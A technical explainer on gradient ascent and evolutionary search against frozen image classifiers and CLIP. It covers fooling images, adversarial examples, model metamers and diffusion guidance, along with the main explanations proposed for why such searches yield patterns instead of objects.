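# Optimizing images against frozen classifiers and CLIP: why the score rises and the picture fails

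## What does it mean to optimize an image against a frozen model?

Optimizing an image against a frozen model means holding a trained network's weights fixed and changing an image until one of the network's outputs is as high as possible. The output might be a classifier's score for "dog", or a measure of how well the image matches a caption. Researchers began doing this to see what the units inside a network respond to. Artists later used the method to make pictures, and it also finds inputs that a network gets badly wrong. Without further constraints, the optimization tends to produce an image that gets a near-perfect score but looks like noise to people, and much of the work in this field aims to produce recognizable images instead.

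A *frozen scorer*, or scorer for short, is a trained model whose weights stay fixed while an optimizer changes an image to raise the model's output.

### The loop

A network takes in an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic such as weighted sums, and returns one or more numbers. Nearly all of these operations have derivatives, so the chain rule gives the derivative of an output number with respect to any weight or pixel. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, while optimizing an image uses those with respect to the pixels.

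Together these pixel derivatives form the gradient: one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. *Gradient ascent on the image* repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score fastest:

1. Start from some image x.
2. Compute the score s(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∇s(x) by backpropagation, the procedure that applies the chain rule from the output back to the input.
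4. Take a small step: replace x with x + η∇s(x), where η is the step size.
5. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range, usually 0 to 1, back to the nearest limit.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the score no longer rises by much.

The steps have to be small because the gradient describes the score only near the current image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates the score near an image I₀ with the linear function w·I + b, where w is the gradient at I₀. A long step leaves the region where this approximation is accurate, so the loop computes a new gradient before each step.

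Methods differ in how they limit pixel values and how many rounds they run. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) starts from random pixels. Instead of clipping, it rescales the whole image after each step so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matches the average norm in the dataset. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) also avoids clipping. It passes unbounded numbers through the tanh function, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, and maps the result onto valid pixel values. Optimization takes from about a hundred to a few thousand rounds.

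The search closely resembles training, as Simonyan and colleagues point out, but with the roles of weights and data exchanged. Training keeps the images and labels fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce an error, while the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise a score. Training therefore has to find one set of weights that works for a whole dataset (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, in Simonyan and colleagues' case), whereas the search only has to raise one score for one image. The search also never changes the scorer, so an odd image that wrongly gets a high score will get the same score again next time.

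### What the search can maximize

The objective can be any differentiable number the network computes, at an inner layer or at the output. In the table, a(i, j, z) is the activation at position (i, j) in channel z of some layer. A channel is the set of outputs from one filter applied at every position in the image. S(c) is the *logit* of class c, the classifier's raw output for that class before the outputs are converted to probabilities.

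| Objective | Quantity to maximize |
| --- | --- |
| Neuron | a(i, j, z) for one position and one channel |
| Channel | Σ a(i, j, z) over all positions, for one channel |
| Whole layer | Σ a(i, j, z)² over all positions and channels |
| Class logit | S(c) |
| Class probability | P(c) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k), with k running over all classes |
| CLIP score | cos(f(x), u), the similarity between an encoded image and an encoded caption |

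The whole-layer objective is the one behind DeepDream, the 2015 technique that amplifies whatever a layer already detects in a photograph.

The choice between logit and probability looks like a technicality, but the two can reward different images. Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives an image logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 1 for fox. The formula in the table, the softmax function, puts the probability of dog at about 0.58. Now push cat and fox down to −4 and leave dog at 2. The probability of dog climbs to 0.995, although the image contains no more evidence of a dog than it did before. The gradient has the same loophole built into it:

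∇ log P(c) = (1 − P(c)) ∇S(c) − Σ P(k) ∇S(k), with the sum over all classes k other than c.

The first term adds evidence for the target class. The second term removes evidence for every other class, and its weights P(k) add up to 1 − P(c), the same as the weight on the first term. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximize the logit, so that the search concentrates on the target class.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also prefer logits but are less sure why they work better. They suggest that the softmax may instead be harder to optimize through. This is plausible because with a thousand classes the starting probability may be around 0.001, and the gradient of the raw probability shrinks in proportion. However, they also tried a standard reformulation meant to make the optimization easier, and it seemed no better than raw probabilities, which is some evidence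 against this explanation.

### How CLIP scores an image

A classifier can score only the classes on its list. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, removes that limit. It has two networks, one that encodes images and one that encodes text. Both output vectors of the same length, so a picture and a sentence become points in one shared space.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image and text encoders on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Each training step encodes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1; it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises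 the similarities of the N real pairs and lowers those of the N² − N mismatched pairs. In effect, the model learns to pick the right text for each image from the N texts, and the right image for each text from the N images. Radford and colleagues used an N of 32,768, so each choice included 32,767 wrong options. A learned factor multiplies the similarities before the softmax and controls how sharply the softmax separates them.

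The text encoder is what makes CLIP usable as a scorer for any text. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer holds one fixed vector of weights per class, and the logit is the dot product of that vector with the image's features (plus a constant). CLIP's text encoder produces such a vector on demand from whatever description it receives. To search against a caption, one encodes the caption once, keeps the resulting vector u, and runs the loop on

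score(x) = cos(f(x), u),

where f is the image encoder. This is the *CLIP score*. Some implementations multiply it by a constant, which changes the size of the gradient but not which images score highest. In Fort and Whitaker's setup f takes the 150,528 pixel values down to 512 numbers, so a great many different images must share nearly the same encoding.

The wording of the caption is part of the objective. Radford and colleagues note that a single word can be ambiguous, since "crane" can mean a bird or a machine and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Single words are also rare among the training texts, which are mostly full sentences. Their default template is therefore "A photo of a" followed by the label.

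### Failures and remedies

An *adversarial example* is an input, found by search, that a model scores in a way people would call plainly wrong. In the classic case, the search starts from a photograph that a network classifies correctly and finds a change, too small for people to see, that makes the network misclassify it. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) traces this effect to work from 2013. An *adversarial pattern* is noise-like or textured content that raises a score without depicting what the score stands for. One remedy is *adversarial training*, which changes the model by training it on inputs perturbed to make it fail. The result is called a *robust model*. The other remedies change the search and leave the model as it is.

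A *prior* is any constraint or model that favours images resembling natural ones. Simonyan and colleagues used one of the simplest. They maximized S(c) − λ‖x‖², where the second term penalizes large pixel values (measured from the average training image) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yosinski and colleagues instead applied the prior after each gradient step, using an operation that makes the image a little more regular, such as a slight blur. The strongest priors are full image generators that have learned from real photographs. Olah and colleagues warn that priors this strong make the pictures look more realistic, but may make it unclear what came from the scorer and what came from the prior.

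An *augmentation* is a random shift, crop, rotation or addition of noise applied to the image before scoring. The search then has to raise the average score over many slightly different versions of the image, so a pattern that raises the score only at one exact pixel alignment helps little. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding away, with new random choices at every step.

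The *parameterization* is the set of numbers that the search changes in place of raw pixels. If the image is x = g(z), the chain rule carries the gradient from x back to z, and the loop updates z. Olah and colleagues let z be Fourier coefficients, which describe the image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine, and scale them so that the search doesn't favor fine detail. Fort and Whitaker build the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224. This takes about 11 million numbers for an image of 150,528 values, so the parameterization rules out almost no images, but it affects which changes are easy to make. A generator's latent code, the short list of numbers from which it draws a picture, is a strong prior because it restricts the search to images the generator can produce.

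Even with these remedies, a higher score may not mean a better picture, so researchers check the gain with a *held-out scorer*, a second model that is not used in the optimization. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, for example, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) optimize images against Google's Gemma 3 and then ask OpenAI's GPT-5 what the images show.

### Diffusion models

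The strongest priors in later sections are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, give the standard recipe. Take a training image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε of the same size:

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises, so that at the last step hardly anything of the image remains. A network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict ε, with the squared difference between the true and the predicted noise as its error. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a small fraction of that prediction, rescales the result slightly and adds some fresh random noise (except at the last step). Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

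This procedure uses no scorer, but it has something in common with gradient ascent. Ho and colleagues observe that the network's prediction acts like a learned gradient of the data density, so each step makes the picture more like the training images. *Classifier guidance* adds a classifier's gradient to each step, multiplied by a factor called the *guidance scale*. Because the half-finished images are noisy, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, train their classifier on noisy images too. A classifier trained on the noise levels that occur during sampling is called *noise-aware*, or time-dependent.

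### Timeline

- **2009.** Erhan and colleagues at the Université de Montréal describe the loop and name it activation maximization. Their images are small: handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12×12.
- **2013.** Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford apply it to the class scores of a large classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.
- **2015.** Google engineers publish pictures made by amplifying what a network detects, in a blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), *Inceptionism*. Google then releases the code as DeepDream, which Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, credit with starting a small art movement.
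- **2021.** CLIP-guided art spreads within months of CLIP's release. The best-documented method, which changes a generator's latent code to raise the CLIP score, is public from April; its paper, by Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), *VQGAN-CLIP*, follows a year later. In May, Dhariwal and Nichol at OpenAI publish classifier guidance for diffusion models.
- **Present.** Wybitul and colleagues run the loop on a vision-language model, matching an image's internal representation to that of a word such as "Jupiter". Developers also tune image generators against *reward models*, scorers trained to predict which images people prefer.

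## What appears when only the score is maximized?

When a search maximizes only the score, the resulting image depends on the starting point and on which changes the experimenter allows. A search that starts from a photograph can end with a picture that looks unchanged. Researchers who started from blank or random images have obtained static, wallpaper-like patterns, and white squares with a few coloured dots.

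### Small changes to a photograph

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier give a photograph x some chosen wrong label l. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a deep network, so they minimized

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is low when the classifier outputs l, and c sets how much the size of the change counts. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Over 64 examples the typical change was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two levels out of the 256 that an ordinary image file uses.

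The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Some of the changes also caused errors in networks that weren't used to find them. Digits altered against one small network caused a 20.3 percent error rate on another with half as many hidden units, while slightly larger random noise caused no errors there.

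### Unrecognizable images with near-certain labels

In these cases people still see the original photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a photograph. They hoped to get recognizable pictures, but got what they named *fooling images*, which people cannot recognize and a classifier labels with near certainty.

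One of their methods was gradient ascent on the image. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and raised the probability of a class until it reached 99.99 percent. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made them easier to recognize and slightly lowered the classifier's confidence.

An evolutionary algorithm also finds fooling images. It stores the highest-scoring image so far for each class, picks a stored image at random, mutates it, and scores the mutant on all classes. The mutant replaces the stored image in any class where it scores higher. The algorithm never computes a gradient, so fooling images are not an artifact of gradient ascent, and finding them does not require access to the weights.

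The evolved images looked different depending on the encoding. When every pixel value mutated independently, the images resembled television static. A classifier of handwritten digits gave such images 99.99 percent confidence within 50 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over its 1,000 classes was 21.59 percent, although 45 classes reached 99 percent or more. In the other encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. With this encoding, AlexNet's median confidence reached 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, similar to its confidence for real photographs.

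These patterned images often contained a fragment of the target class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. A person who knows the label can often see the connection, but would not have guessed the label from the picture. Visitors to a website had used the same encoding to breed recognizable pictures by picking the ones they liked, so the encoding does not explain the failure. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, the classifier's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies were adding to the score.

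Yosinski and colleagues describe the output of unconstrained gradient ascent as "hacks", which include extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns (fine texture that changes from one pixel to the next) and copies of common motifs with no global structure. The hacks also tend to fill the image. Even when one part already shows what the unit responds to, the gradient at the other pixels is rarely zero, so those pixels change too, each adding a little to the score.

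AlexNet is an old network, and its low median for static might suggest that it resisted such images. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two later networks with a larger budget. It also added a simpler search, which starts from a black image, changes one random colour value at a time, and keeps the change only if the confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence over 1,000 classes after 50,000 scored images per class.

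| Network | Static | Regular patterns | Sparse dots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 99.9% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network | 79.5% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 99.5% | 92.4% | 99.6% |

So AlexNet's figure in 2014 was low mostly because the search was short. The sparse images changed between 1 and 4 percent of the black canvas. The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with static. With the original budget of 8,000 scored images per class, its median was already 95 percent, against 26 percent for AlexNet and 29 percent for ResNet-50.

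One response is to retrain the classifier to put its fooling images in a class of their own. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, the median confidence for newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but on digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. Gupta and colleagues found a clear benefit in only one of nine combinations of network and search, static against ResNet-50. However, they retrained only the last layer, which is a weaker remedy than retraining the whole network.

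Some of these images fail when scored by a model that was not used to optimize them. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns on one AlexNet and tested them on a second AlexNet with different starting weights. The second network gave the same label to about 64 percent of the patterns, but both networks were at least 99 percent confident for only 6 percent. GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave the same label as AlexNet to roughly one image in five. Averaging the scores of three networks slowed the search, but evolution still found images with at least 90 percent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

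### One image for ten paintings

CLIP can score one image against any number of captions. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for a single image that would beat the real pictures on many captions at once. Their captions were the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, among them the "Mona Lisa", "The Starry Night" and "Guernica". The search maximized the lowest of the ten CLIP scores,

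min over k of cos(f(x), uₖ),

where f(x) is the encoded image and uₖ is the encoding of the k-th caption. An average would have allowed the search to match a few titles very well and neglect the others.

They ran the search in three ways:

- **Gradient ascent** from a random image, for 1,000 steps. The result looks like noise.
- **Evolutionary search** over the latent code of the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. This needs no gradients from CLIP, but took 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each. The result is an unrecognizable, grainy pattern with strong contrasts.
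- **Projected gradient descent** from an existing picture. After every step, the method clips each pixel value to within 15 levels of the original, on the scale from 0 to 255. The picture stays recognizable, with some visible artifacts, and is unrelated to the artworks.

| Image | CLIP score on the ten titles |
| --- | --- |
| Each artwork, with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Each artwork, with the other titles | 0.03 to 0.20 |
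| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.45 to 0.49 |

Both gradient-based images scored much higher for every artwork's title than the artwork itself did. The evolved image outscored nine of the artworks and tied with "Las Meninas" at 0.33. The gradient-ascent image scored only 0.24 for "Random noise image", a fair description of it that was not among the search targets.

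The effect extends beyond ten titles. A single image optimized by gradient ascent for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.92 percent of the real validation photographs of those classes. It also outscored, on average, 87.3 percent of the photographs in the 975 classes it was not optimized for. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to overlap in meaning between classes. In a separate test, images they optimized for half the terms under a noun such as "dog" or "vegetable" scored nearly as well on the other half.

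*Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* had tested the same kind of carry-over in January 2021, about a week after CLIP's release. Fort used CLIP to sort small photographs into ten categories by comparing them with words such as "airplane" and "frog". Fewer than 100 gradient steps typically altered a photograph enough for CLIP to give a wrong category more than 90 percent probability. Fort then replaced the words with related ones. A photograph of an airplane altered to score as "frog" also scored as "toad". Another, altered to score as "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers" better than "vehicle that flies in the air". The effect was much weaker for long descriptions like these, and Fort gives examples instead of success rates.

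Fort concludes that the altered picture really does look like a deer to CLIP, and that the attack does not exploit a quirk of one label. This is true of CLIP's own encoding, but CLIP encodes related captions similarly, so moving an image's encoding towards "frog" will usually move it towards "toad" too. The result therefore cannot show that the image has anything in common with a frog outside CLIP's encoding.

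### The gap between images and captions

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to the *modality gap*, the separation between the regions that encoded images and encoded texts occupy in CLIP's shared space. Even a photograph and a caption that fit each other well usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, so real photographs leave the upper part of the scale, which goes up to 1, empty. An image unlike any photograph might be encoded outside the photographs' region and closer to the captions, and could then score higher than the photographs on many captions at once.

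To test this, they computed the average image encoding and the average text encoding on ImageNet. They then shifted every image encoding toward the text side by a quarter of the distance between the two averages, and every text encoding by the same amount in the opposite direction, which roughly halves the gap. The existing fooling images for 25 classes outscored 98 to almost 100 percent of the real photographs before the shift and 1 to 3 percent after it.

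New searches against the shifted model did better, producing images that outscored 39 to 63 percent of the photographs, depending on the method. These figures are more relevant to a scorer under search, because an optimizer works against whatever model is in place. The experiment is good evidence that the gap makes the search easier, but it doesn't show that the gap is necessary for the failure. The most recent tests below show the same kind of failure in encoders that have no text side.

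### Matching a whole representation

A class score or a caption score is a single number, so maximizing it may constrain the image too little. For example, a few orange patches on blue may be enough to separate "starfish" from 999 other classes. *Model metamers* address this concern because they are images that produce nearly the same activations as a particular photograph across a whole layer of a model.

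In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues generated model metamers by starting from white noise and changing the pixels until the activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph. They kept an image only if this match was far closer than the match between random pairs of photographs, and the model gave both images the same label. In a network where each layer feeds the next, a match at one layer also produces a match at all later layers.

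People then sorted the metamers into 16 object categories. They did well on images matched at early layers, which resemble the original photograph. For the latest layers, their accuracy fell to near chance (about 6 percent), while the models recognized the metamers as well as the original photographs. Many of the late-layer images looked like noise. This happened in all five standard classifiers that Feather and colleagues tested first and in five more trained on larger datasets. Self-supervised models, which learn without category labels, gave similar results.

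A richer target is therefore not enough to produce a recognizable picture. Other models usually failed to recognize these metamers too, and the ones they recognized best were largely the ones people recognized best. Much of what each model ignores thus seems specific to that model. Some changes to training and architecture made the metamers easier to recognize, though never as easy as natural images.

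### Do newer and larger models still fail?

Scale has not removed the effect in any encoder that researchers have optimized images against. Freiberger and colleagues found that BLIP and SigLIP, two successors to CLIP, gave fooling images higher scores than real photographs. A CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder did somewhat better, scoring fooling images only as high as the photographs.

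In the most recent test, *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) started from a white square and tried 50,000 random changes to single colour values, keeping only those that raised the score. Against OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the search changed about 440 of the 150,528 values, or 0.3 percent. The resulting images look like white squares with scattered coloured dots. They scored 0.33 on average for their intended captions, such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", while real photographs of the right class averaged 0.27. In 94.1 percent of cases, the intended caption scored higher for the image than any of the other 999. Images with the same number of dots in random positions and colours did no better than chance.

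They repeated the test on DINOv3, a recent encoder that learns from images alone. The target was the average encoding of 50 photographs of a class. The intended class came first in 96.5 percent of cases for the small version of the model, 85.8 percent for the medium one and 72.5 percent for the large one. Every search used no gradients and had the same budget of 50,000 proposals, so the larger versions may only appear more resistant. The AlexNet results show how much a longer search can change the outcome. Vision encoders several times larger exist, and the trend might continue in them.

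The dotted images are fragile. Mild JPEG compression, small crops, blurring and resizing sharply reduced their success. They also rarely worked on other encoders. Of the images that succeeded against one OpenCLIP model, about 1 percent worked on another that differs mainly in patch size, so checking with a held-out scorer would have exposed nearly all of them. *FoCLIP* (2025) describes a similar fragility in images optimized to raise their CLIP score while preserving visual quality. Converting them to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2 percent on average, compared with 8.5 percent for the originals.

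Larger models do perform better on a different kind of test. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs with noise, geometric masks, style changes and other alterations, and measured how often this made 36 models mislabel them. The failure rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by about 13 for every tenfold increase in model size. But these distortions were fixed in advance, not optimized against the model's score, and progress on them may not predict how models respond to search. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to common image corruptions and how well people could recognize the models' metamers.

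## Why does the search find patterns instead of objects?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these failures, based on the number of pixels, patterns in the training data that people cannot see, what training leaves undetermined, how convolutional networks shrink an image, and how much information an encoding discards. These explanations are mostly compatible, but none covers all the results so far.

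### Many small changes add up

The simplest explanation uses a linear scorer instead of a deep network. The scorer multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each weight is ±1/√150,528 (about ±0.0026), with the sign chosen at random, and the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The scores of natural images then have a standard deviation of about 0.25. The variance of the score, averaged over random sign patterns, equals the average variance of a pixel, 0.25². Correlations between neighbouring pixels don't change this, because the contributions from pairs of different pixels average to zero.

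Now move every pixel value by 1/255, a single level in an ordinary image file, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every one of these changes raises the score, and the total rise is

150,528 × (1/255) × (1/√150,528) = √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52.

That is a shift of about six standard deviations, caused by a change too small to see. If the same one-level changes had random directions, they would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only 0.004. This is why Szegedy and colleagues found that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

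*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. With n pixel values, an average weight of size m and changes of size ε, the score rises by εmn. If the signs are random, the natural variation grows only with √n, so the rise outgrows it as images get bigger. For a handwritten digit of 28×28 pixels, the same one-level change would raise the score by 0.11, less than half a standard deviation.

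The argument also applies to images with only a few altered pixels, because only the total size of the changes matters for this scorer. Changing every pixel value by one level adds up to the same total as moving 590 values across their full range. The white squares with coloured dots that fooled OpenCLIP had about 440 altered values. If each of those moved across its full range in the right direction, the linear score would rise by 1.13, or 4.5 standard deviations.

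However, this result depends heavily on the signs being random. If the weights were instead positive on the left half of the image and negative on the right, the score would be 194 times the difference in average brightness between the halves. With a typical difference of 0.1, photographs would vary in score by about 19, and a rise of 1.52 would be hardly noticeable.

More pixels don't automatically make the effect stronger, although *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists this as a prediction of the linear view. If each pixel and its weight are copied into a 2×2 block, the image has four times as many values, but the natural variation in the score and the rise in the score both grow by a factor of four. The effect requires weights whose pattern differs from the way photographs vary, and the linear argument does not explain why a trained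 model would have them.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close to linear because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. To test this, they used the *fast gradient sign method*, which takes a single step and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the model's error. With a step of 0.25, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9 percent of handwritten digits. A deep network misclassified 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its errors. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near a particular stored point, misclassified 55.4 percent, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2 percent.

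Linearity would also explain high scores for images that look like nothing. A linear score keeps rising the further an image moves in the right direction, even far from any training image. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the digit classifiers 10,000 images of random noise, the deep network assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98 percent of cases, and the RBF network never did. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one gradient step from random noise produced a fooling image for a chosen class 75 percent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the regular patterns in Nguyen and colleagues' images came from the encoding and were not needed to fool the networks. They concede that producing fooling images may be harder with a thousand classes than with ten.

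The strict version of the linear view fails for deep networks. Many networks are linear within small regions of the input space, with a different slope in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a photograph and its altered version lie in different regions, and that moving in the fast gradient sign direction crosses more regions than moving in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. I would hesitate to accept that conclusion for a short step, which can cross many regions while the network's slope changes little.

 

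Over hundreds of steps, though, the slope changes a great deal, and the linear argument no longer predicts where the search will end.

### Patterns that really predict the label

A trained model may respond strongly to fine patterns because they helped it classify the training photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

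They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to every image:

average over the data of [ min over small δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

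To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, they built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class as the target, say "cat".
2. Use an ordinary classifier to find a small change that makes it label the photograph "cat".
3. Put the altered photograph, which still looks like a dog, into a new training set with the label "cat".
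4. Train a new classifier on the new set, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They chose the target class either at random for each photograph or by a fixed rule that assigns every photograph of one class to the same new class. The table gives the accuracy on the unaltered test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
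| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because learning from the visible content leads to wrong answers. A classifier that learned to call dog-like pictures "cat" would get real dogs wrong. The new classifier still reached 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10 percent, so the small changes must have carried information that also holds for real cats.

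Ilyas and colleagues discuss two replies that limit the result. Gabriel Goh showed that with random labels, the small changes also shift some robust features slightly towards the target, and that this leak alone gives a little accuracy. The leak cannot explain the fixed-rule result, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful about real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples *adversarial bugs*. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples.

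The experiment also made small changes to photographs, while a search from a blank canvas can make much larger ones. A texture that predicts "dog" at the strength found in photographs may predict nothing at fifty times that strength, yet the score may keep rising.

### What training leaves undetermined

Training checks a classifier's outputs and never directly checks its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show how much freedom this leaves. Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to the logits of all classes. The probability of class c becomes

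exp(S(c) + g) / Σₖ exp(S(k) + g) = exp(g) exp(S(c)) / (exp(g) Σₖ exp S(k)) = P(c).

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities for every image stay the same, as do the training loss and the accuracy. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇S(c) to ∇S(c) + ∇g. Let g(x) be −K‖x − x₀‖², where x₀ is a photograph of a teapot and K is very large. Gradient ascent on any logit, whether for "dog" or "violin", will now end at a picture of a teapot.

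*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made such a change to VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps of which parts of a photograph matter were badly distorted when computed from logits, highlighting the upper left corner, but stayed the same when computed from probabilities.

The proof applies to searches that maximize a logit, as Simonyan and colleagues and *Feature Visualization* recommend, but not to searches that maximize log-probability. In the formula for ∇ log P(c), the shift adds (1 − P(c))∇g in the first term and subtracts Σ P(k)∇g in the second. These amounts are equal, so they cancel.

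CLIP is an intermediate case. It is trained both to pick the right text for each image and to pick the right image for each text. A shift that depends only on the image cancels in the first task, as before, but affects the loss in the second if it differs between images. This constrains the CLIP score only on images in the training batches, and a search soon moves away from those.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites the proof as a reason to distrust ordinary classifier guidance, and extends it to noise-aware classifiers. But guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, so the proof does not apply to it. The paper also argues that adversarial training removes the freedom, because the loss then depends on the model's gradients. Adversarial training does not remove it for this particular shift, because the two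 networks give the same probabilities for every input, including the perturbed ones, and so have equal adversarial losses.

The weaker claim that accurate probabilities don't guarantee accurate gradients does hold for guidance. Adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to a function changes its value by at most ε but changes its slope by up to εm, which has no upper limit as m grows. Srinivas and Fleuret mention this in an appendix, and Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) develop it in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*. They simulated a two-class problem in 50 dimensions and multiplied the true probability by 1 + sin(n·x₁)/n over part of the space, where x₁ is the first coordinate. As n rose from 10 to 1,000, the average error in the probabilities (the KL divergence) fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the guidance gradient stayed at about 0.34.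 With a taller ripple, the error in the probabilities still fell, but the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300.

So a low loss alone does not guarantee accurate guidance. Sahu and colleagues also prove that a low loss is enough if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities, a condition that depends partly on the noise in the images. Under their conditions, a KL divergence of ε² keeps the mean squared gradient error to roughly dε, where d is the number of dimensions. They caution that typical deep networks may not meet all these conditions.

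These proofs show what gradients could look like, but the gradients of real classifiers are far from arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit behaves a little like a measure of how common an image is within its class. To test this, they trained four versions of one network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. One version used *score matching*, which pushes the logit's gradient towards the gradient of the real data density. Another used *anti-score-matching*, which pushes it away, and a third penalized large gradients. They then ran gradient ascent on the logits of each version and gave the resulting images to a separately trained classifier.

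| Version | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

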